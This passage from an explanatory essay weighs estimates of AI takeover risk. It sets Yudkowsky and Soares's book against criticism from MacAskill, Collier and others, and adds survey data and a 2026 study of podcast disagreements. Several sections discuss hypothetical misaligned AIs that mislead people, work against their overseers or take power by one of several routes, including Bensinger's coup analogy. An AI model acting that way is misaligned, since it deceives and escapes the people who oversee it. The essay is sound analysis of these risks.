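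New evidence may change several numbers at once. The second forecaster might conclude that opaque trained networks are much harder to align than the hand-written programs people once expected. To keep the total at 92.1% after lowering P(fast), the forecaster would have to raise the risk given a slow takeoff from 30% to about 89%.

The value of a slowdown also depends on how likely a slow takeoff is to be fatal. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* notes that the book does not offer building AI more slowly as an option. That omission makes sense if a slow takeoff has about a 95% chance of being fatal, but if the chance is 30%, a slower takeoff would be one of the best things anyone could arrange.

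### How likely experts thought a fast takeoff was

Yudkowsky's early expectation of a fast takeoff was never the usual view among people who worked on AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and got 170 replies. They asked respondents to imagine a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75% chance within thirty years.

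The survey also asked how likely it was that such machines would lead to an existential catastrophe in the long run.

| Group | Superintelligence within two years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 15% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 8% |
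| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 6% |

The groups that thought a fast takeoff more likely also expected more danger. But four groups are too few to establish a connection, and people who attend a conference on general AI may be unusual in both respects. The answers also predate large language models, so they only record what people thought then and are no guide to the takeoff itself.

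Not all recent estimates have moved towards a slower takeoff. Rob Bensinger of MIRI cites Christiano as an example in his reply to MacAskill's criticism of the book (Bensinger, 2025, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Christiano put the chance of a hard takeoff at 30% in 2018. Four years later, he said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he then lost. For the second forecaster, raising P(fast) from 30% to 50% would increase the total risk from about 51% to 65%.

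MIRI's statement *The Problem* also says AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. One reason it gives is that giving an AI ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips.

### MacAskill and the 200-foot cliff

MacAskill's criticism mainly concerned the risk of a slow takeoff. He thought it "misguided" to treat a gradual ramp-up to superintelligence as having little or no value. He had also hoped Yudkowsky and Soares would update their views in light of recent machine learning and answer criticism of their older arguments, but was disappointed on both counts.

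Bensinger answered that nobody should be confident of a gradual takeoff. Trend lines in AI tend to hold for a few years before something changes, and nobody can tell from a smooth curve on a test when an AI will acquire a particular dangerous ability. But his main claim was that a gradual takeoff would hardly help. He compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, since the driver probably dies either way.

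He illustrated this with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but eventually it is large enough for a coup. The general's behaviour before that day is weak evidence about what he will do afterwards. Even if his rulers can read his mind and train him to stop thinking about coups, they do so while he is too weak to stage one, and the training has to hold once he is strong enough.

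The example shows that gradual growth does not remove the dangerous moment. It does not show that the general will probably rebel, or that his rulers could learn nothing useful about generals while the army was small. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, Bensinger must also believe that people would use the extra time badly.

Asked how much alignment progress humans and weaker AIs could make during a race to superintelligence, he answers "basically none". He thinks even slightly superhuman AIs would get visibly stuck, mislead people with confident mistakes or work against them. In his view, more time would help no more than having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold. Claude agents have outdone human researchers on a narrow safety problem, which is some evidence against "none".

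In a comment on Bensinger's reply, MacAskill described the risk of an AI takeover as "high, but not extremely high", giving 1% to 40% as an example. His own estimate was 1% to 10%. His best guess was that once AI did all AI research, it would make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. He put the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10% to 20%, and suspected that expecting a smaller one might explain much of his relative optimism.

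The same formula applies to his figures. If the larger explosion has at most a 20% chance and the total risk is at most 10%, the risk without such an explosion is at most 12.5%. Yudkowsky's 99.5% estimate implies a risk of at least 95% from slow takeoffs, even if he is 90% sure of a fast one. The two men may define fast and slow differently, but different views about speed alone could not produce a gap this large.

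MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that alignment work would fall short, even with extra time and help from roughly human-level AIs. Another commenter asked why anyone should be confident that the work would be enough. That doubt is a good reason to be cautious, but it does not support a risk estimate of 99%. Someone who doesn't know whether the work will be enough should give an estimate in the middle.

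Bensinger had argued that even a one-in-ten chance of ruin would be intolerable, since nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds of crashing. MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. Bensinger had also thought MacAskill favoured racing to superintelligence. After Shlegeris and others objected, Bensinger apologised in case he was wrong, and said that agreement about slowing down and monitoring AI mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50% or much higher.

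### An estimate that no change of story lowers

Collier made MacAskill's complaint about updating in sharper terms, writing that Yudkowsky and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors". In 2006, she argued, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AIs by hand and thought that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. Companies now train neural networks instead, and in the book Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien values because nobody can design such networks in detail. The conclusion has stayed the same even though both the technology and the argument have changed. She also thought they used facts about current AI when those facts supported their case and fell back on pure reasoning otherwise.

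Harms disputed her history. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky's worry had always been that nobody knew how to write the right values into an AI, or how to write a process that would arrive at them. On this account, neural networks made an existing problem worse. Bensinger likewise thinks the situation looks far more dire than it did in 2010. MIRI once worried about an AI that cared about most of what people value but missed something important, and he says current methods are too crude to get even that close.

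So Yudkowsky and his colleagues have responded to some evidence, but the evidence in these examples made them more worried. Evidence that should reassure them is a harder test. AI safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that AI has taken years to climb from the level of a "village idiot" towards Einstein's, which Yudkowsky had not expected. This may give people time to use AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research. Mowshowitz, who recommends the book but thinks its authors overconfident, calls this extra time a major source of hope, although he expects it to last years, not decades.

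This kind of evidence should lower the estimated risk of a slow takeoff, unless such AIs turn out to be useless for the work, as Bensinger expects. He complains that every year AI fails to transform alignment research and people say "Maybe next year!" He asks what result would convince them that the plan was failing. That is a fair question, and MIRI should be equally ready to say what result would show that the plan was working.

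The other defence is that an AI could take over in many ways, so giving up one scenario changes the estimate of risk little. The AI critic Gary Marcus had objected that the book's scenarios consist of one improbable event after another. Mowshowitz replied that an AI whose plan fails at one step can try something else.

Suppose a misaligned AI has three independent ways to take over, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 99.2%. If critics prove that one of the three is impossible, the chance is still 96%. Dropping foom or molecular machines from the story might lower the estimate of risk about as little.

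But every one of these routes begins with a misaligned AI. If there is a 60% chance that the first AI able to take over is misaligned, the total risk is 59.5% with three routes and 57.6% with two. The estimate is as stable as before but far from certainty. Having many routes can therefore explain why Yudkowsky's estimate stays about the same when the story changes, but not why it is so close to 100%. An estimate that high also depends on his claim that people will fail to align the AI, whatever the speed, which the one-try argument does not prove.

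### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out where arguments about AI risk diverge. They analyzed the long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, which made 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For these, the models looked for "root" disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

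| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. Forecasts cause more than twice as many root disagreements as their share of the premises would suggest, while the speakers argue relatively little about values or the present state of AI. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. The reasons people give in an interview may also differ from their real ones.

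The study does not count beliefs about speed separately. Some are forecasts, such as the prediction that AI will improve gradually, and others are causal claims, such as the claim that fast progress will outrun human oversight. The share of disagreement that comes from speed could therefore be higher or lower than 25.7%.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and one of the guests, thinks people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually. Another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. The models found seven disagreements between them. One was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four others depended on that question. If the two men agreed about speed, they would still disagree about whether well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether humanity's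 past success with countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance.
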